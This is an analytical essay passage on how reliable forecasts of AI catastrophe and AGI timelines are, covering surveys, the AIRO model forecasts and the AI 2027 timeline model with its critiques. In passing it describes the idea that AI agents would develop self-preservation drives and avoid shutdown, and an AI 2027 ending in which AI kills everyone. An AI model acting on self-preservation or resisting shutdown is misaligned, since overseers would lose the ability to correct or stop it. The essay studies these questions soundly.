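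Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on the kind of questions intelligence analysts face, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language. In the crudest version, every forecast above 50% became 75% and every forecast below 50% became 25%. If the lost detail had been meaningless, the Brier scores would have stayed about the same, or even improved, since rounding also makes overconfident forecasts less extreme.

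The average score worsened by 31% with two categories, 12% with three, and about 2% with seven equal ones. For superforecasters, the average losses were 562%, 236% and 40%, while the median losses were much smaller, at 142%, 55% and 10%. These percentages are so large because superforecasters' errors were tiny to begin with. A 95% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.0025, while a 75% forecast scores 0.0625, which is 25 times worse.

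People who forecast without a formula can make finer distinctions than words like "likely" allow. The average superforecaster could reliably tell apart about 11 levels of probability. Numeracy and education made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill, but an hour of training in probability helped. This is strong evidence against the claim that a percentage is meaningless unless someone calculated it.

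It is much weaker evidence for p(doom). On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed. The tournament's two medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, also both fall in the lowest of seven equal categories, which runs from 0 to about 14%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding answers in that range to about 7% made the average score worse but the median score slightly better. Superforecasters lost accuracy on both measures, so their small probabilities contained information, at least about events a few months away.

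### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, including 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer for AI extinction was 1 in 30 million.

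The estimate had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. A 2% chance of AI extinction would be a national emergency, while a 1 in 30 million chance is a hundred times smaller than the chance of being killed by lightning.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, which may raise their answers, and a list of very rare events may lower them. Either way, most of these respondents can't have had a firm credence for the survey to record.

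It is unclear whether the same is true of experts. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the experts' high figures might also come from the percentage format. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader replied that even if the superforecasters' answers fell only a thousandfold, the estimates would look completely different. That reply is fair, and the follow-up survey can't settle the question because it included neither experts nor superforecasters.

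Experts' views are at least coherent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the other see future AI as an agent that will develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Respondents who knew less about it were more likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks.

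Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. The correlation is weak (−0.23), and the causation could be reversed, since people who find AI risk implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also gave participants one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and none clearly changed their views. This result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation, though a few minutes' reading may be too little to change anyone's mind. The sample is also a problem, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

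Field asked people how much they agreed with various statements and did not ask for probabilities, but the clusters may help explain why the tournament's debates failed to produce agreement. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool and someone who thinks of it as an agent can draw opposite conclusions about extinction from the same benchmark result.

### The 2026 estimates, from experts and from AI models

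The institute now surveys a standing group of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 people from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. Narayanan and Tetlock are among the paper's authors.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The experts' median was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. They put the risk by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 5% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

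In September the institute launched AIRO, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, in which four leading AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro) forecast similar risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model makes new forecasts every week by choosing its own web searches, reading the sources and submitting probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO reports the median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, which appear below with the earlier figures.

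| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | more than 10% of humans die within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | more than 10% of humans die within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
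| Expert panel, 2026 | more than 10% of people die within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's models, 2026 | an event kills at least 10% of humans | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Neither 2026 figure is an estimate of extinction risk or directly comparable with Hubinger's 10%. Even the institute's launch post describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, though it covers a broader set of outcomes. The 2026 experts give lower risks than the AI experts of 2022, although AI has advanced much faster than the tournament's forecasters expected. But the two groups of experts are different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

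The case for taking AIRO seriously is that AI models have become very good forecasters. Superforecasters were still ahead of GPT-4.5 when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger tested it in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up on its benchmark of real-world questions. By November, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

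Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to the comparison on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. But better human scores would not show whether skill on these questions extends to catastrophes.

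There are several reasons to doubt that it does. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters say that AI does best where data are plentiful and struggles where they are sparse. Some of the benchmark's questions come with a prediction market's current price, and Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no human or AI forecaster had reliably beaten that price by August. A forecaster could therefore do very well by copying the market, but no market offers a useful price for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

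Another weakness is in predicting AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year, according to Alexander. He mentions a long list of misses that Benjamin Todd compiled. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one. If AIRO's models also underestimate AI progress, their catastrophe estimates could be too low, though faster progress might bring better defences.

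The models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 also vary, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These estimates are not independent of human opinion, because a model that searches the web can find the experts' published figures and adjust its own.

AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. They cover cyberattacks, epidemics and incidents with misaligned AI, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The human panel answered a question with a lower threshold, about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts' median probability for such an event by 2050 was 62%, and they thought that if it happens at all, it has an even chance of happening by 2035.

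## The AI 2027 forecast and whether an explicit model grounds a timeline

Critics make the same "just vibes" charge against AGI timelines, and some of their best evidence comes from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. On the question of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. On a separate question that asked the same about every occupation, it reached 50% only in 2116.

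The answers to the task and occupation questions are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks and machines that beat humans at every task should be able to do every job. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, which may have made full automation seem harder. Different numbers of people answered the two questions (1,714 and 774), so the gap doesn't prove that any individual held contradictory views.

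A second result in the survey is clearer evidence for the charge. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the all-tasks milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Although both groups were asked about the same event, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first and 34 for the second. This difference is much smaller than the 600,000-fold change in the public's extinction estimates, but these respondents were experts.

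AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends merging the task and occupation answers into one forecast. This produces a single date but doesn't make the beliefs behind it more coherent. Even coherent beliefs could still have been inaccurate. When AI Impacts reran its survey in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems.

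### Extrapolating the time horizon

An explicit model might do better, because building one forces a forecaster to say how the parts of a prediction fit together. The best-known attempt is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI could automate its own development during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* simulates one step in that scenario, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply.

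The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, and an AI has a one-hour horizon if it completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic required 80% success instead, which put the leading model's horizon at 15 minutes in March 2025. METR's data showed the horizon doubling about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and they settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

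They then had to choose a target horizon and the shape of the curve. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years, at 2,000 hours a year, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that doublings would slow down. These curves exclude any speedup from AI doing AI research, which the simulation adds separately.

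Round numbers show how much depends on the shape. Suppose the horizon is 1 hour today, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the target is 20,000 hours. That is about 14.3 doublings, since 2 to the power of 14.3 is roughly 20,000. At a constant pace they take 14.3 × 4.5, or about 64 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

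which comes to about 35 months. The sum can never exceed 45 months, however large the target. Other rates give quite different answers:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to reach 20,000 hours | Most months any target can take |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | no limit |
| 5% | 47 | 90 |
| 10% | 35 | 45 |
| 15% | 27 | 30 |

A target a hundred times larger would add about 30 months at a constant pace but only 5 months at the 10% rate. This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic chose targets 80 times apart and both got a median of 2027 from this method.

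### A physicist reads the code

In June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon within a few years wherever it starts. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland and Jurkovic had neither explained the 10% nor allowed for uncertainty about it. They had no theory to derive it from, and Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint about extinction forecasts.

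Lifland's preferred method starts by estimating when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In the write-up, this date comes from a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal also found that the code ignores the fit and uses a range that each forecaster typed in. A graph that members of the team had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model either, and its caption put the gain per doubling at 15%. Titotal then drew six curves that one could defend from METR's data. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive in less than a year, in about ten years, never, or somewhere in between.

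The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. It published its full answer in December 2025 as the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team conceded the problems with RE-Bench and a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median by about 9 months. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few the team made on its own, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

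They kept the accelerating curve and now think 45% was too low. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is ever built, the doublings must get shorter at some point. This is a good argument for eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate. In most runs of Lifland's own revised model, acceleration starts later.

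The AI Futures Project argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That month it also added a disclaimer to the original forecast, saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### What the model adds to the intuition

The disclaimer is a partial concession to the charge. The 10%, the target and the odds on each curve are all judgments. But other people can find and change these judgments in the model, which they can't do with Hubinger's 10%. *The practical value of flawed models*, for example, says the accelerating curve looked suspicious and reports setting its probability to about zero in the published code.

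Lifland's May 2025 revision also lists how far each change moved the median. Under the time-horizon method, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research added 13 months. Making the 10% rate uncertain added only one month, presumably because higher and lower rates largely cancelled out. Most people arguing about the forecast would not have guessed by intuition that diminishing returns mattered so much more.

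Forecasters who used the model still disagreed. With the method that starts from RE-Bench, Jurkovic got a median of 2027, Lifland got 2028, and professional forecasters at FutureSearch got 2032. Lifland then moved to 2030 to account for factors the model left out. FutureSearch's commentary, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, notes that it is hard to consider every factor when working within a model, which gives forecasting by feel one advantage.

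In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland confirms that the scenario's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, so the date did not come from the finished simulation. The simulation is better understood as a check on whether 2027 was plausible. With so many adjustable inputs, that check is easy to pass, though it did lead the team to change their minds.

### Three revisions in a year

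At the end of 2025 the team released a new model, which forecasts when AI companies will have an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful for writing code that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), these had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

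Part of that change came from new METR measurements, and another part came from Kokotajlo cutting the required horizon from 3 years to 1 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. At his doubling time of four months, that cut shortens the timeline by about six months. It may well have been a sensible response to using the model, but it based a parameter on the kind of impression that critics call a vibe.

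In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The measure also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. This difference is more than four doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the original rate.

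They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the excess over one doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But the starting figure is itself disputed. An internal Anthropic survey gave 4x, which would cut the wait to 13 months, while a METR study gave at most 1.2x, which would extend it to 33. (METR thought its own figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.)

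A third method, based on company revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs to all three methods. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, but admit they may have been biased anyway.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The largest revision followed on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. That is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only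 a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people revising their timelines after the same METR report, so their agreement counts for less than if each had found separate evidence. The new dates are based on a wide estimate and a guess, although both come from people who had studied what was happening inside the company.

A single correct date is weak evidence that the method behind it was good, because two errors can cancel out. If superhuman coders arrive in 2027, the original model's August 2027 median will look better than the corrected model's November 2029, but the bug will still have been a modelling error.

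### Most forecasters expected slower progress

There is more evidence on shorter forecasts. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, a pattern that also appeared in the 2022 tournament's AI benchmarks. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

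Most forecasters had expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who is on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd's errors came partly from uncertainty over whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, which led to forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

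These results count against the idea that timelines are mostly hype. But the misses, like those on the tournament's benchmarks, aren't independent, and forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The results also show that thousands of people's intuitions can be wrong in the same direction, in which case averaging their answers doesn't help much.

AI 2027 did well by this standard. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own forecast, and the figure depends on how one averages the measures. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

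Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, is not impressed by such successes. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) argues that scenarios like AI 2027 draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, whose companies are receiving trillions of dollars to make those scenarios happen. Recht calls them "design documents, not forecasts." He also compares them to World3, the computer simulation behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, and thinks charts and simulations make such predictions look more objective than they are. If he is right, an explicit model could make Valentine's problem worse, because listeners would have even more reason to assume that a reliable procedure produced the date.

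Todd's finding that company leaders were among the best forecasters fits Recht's account. But a forecast can be good evidence even when the forecaster wants it to come true, as a builder's schedule is for when a house will be finished. Companies can decide how many chips to buy, but not whether a larger model will prove a theorem. Recht is more convincing about what the forecasts leave open. If progress depends on huge investment, investors and governments can change the date. Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which is a different question from when AGI will arrive.

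### From benchmarks to AGI, and from AGI to doom

Correct predictions about the next year or two are a much better reason to trust a forecaster's prediction for the following year than their date for AGI, because curves that end far apart can start close together. In the worked example, the first three doublings take 13.5 months at a constant pace and 12.2 months at the accelerating one, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. The two curves reach 20,000 hours 29 months apart. Neither shows whether an AI that passes the tests can also choose research projects, manage a team or work without clear instructions.

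Evidence about dates bears even less directly on p(doom). Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, so someone who thinks having that time matters should worry more. How much more depends on how hard alignment is and what governments do, and no benchmark score measures either. AI 2027 has two endings that share a timeline until they branch. In one, the AI companies keep racing and AI kills everyone, while in the other they slow down and humanity survives. Every prediction before the branch could come true without showing which ending is more likely.
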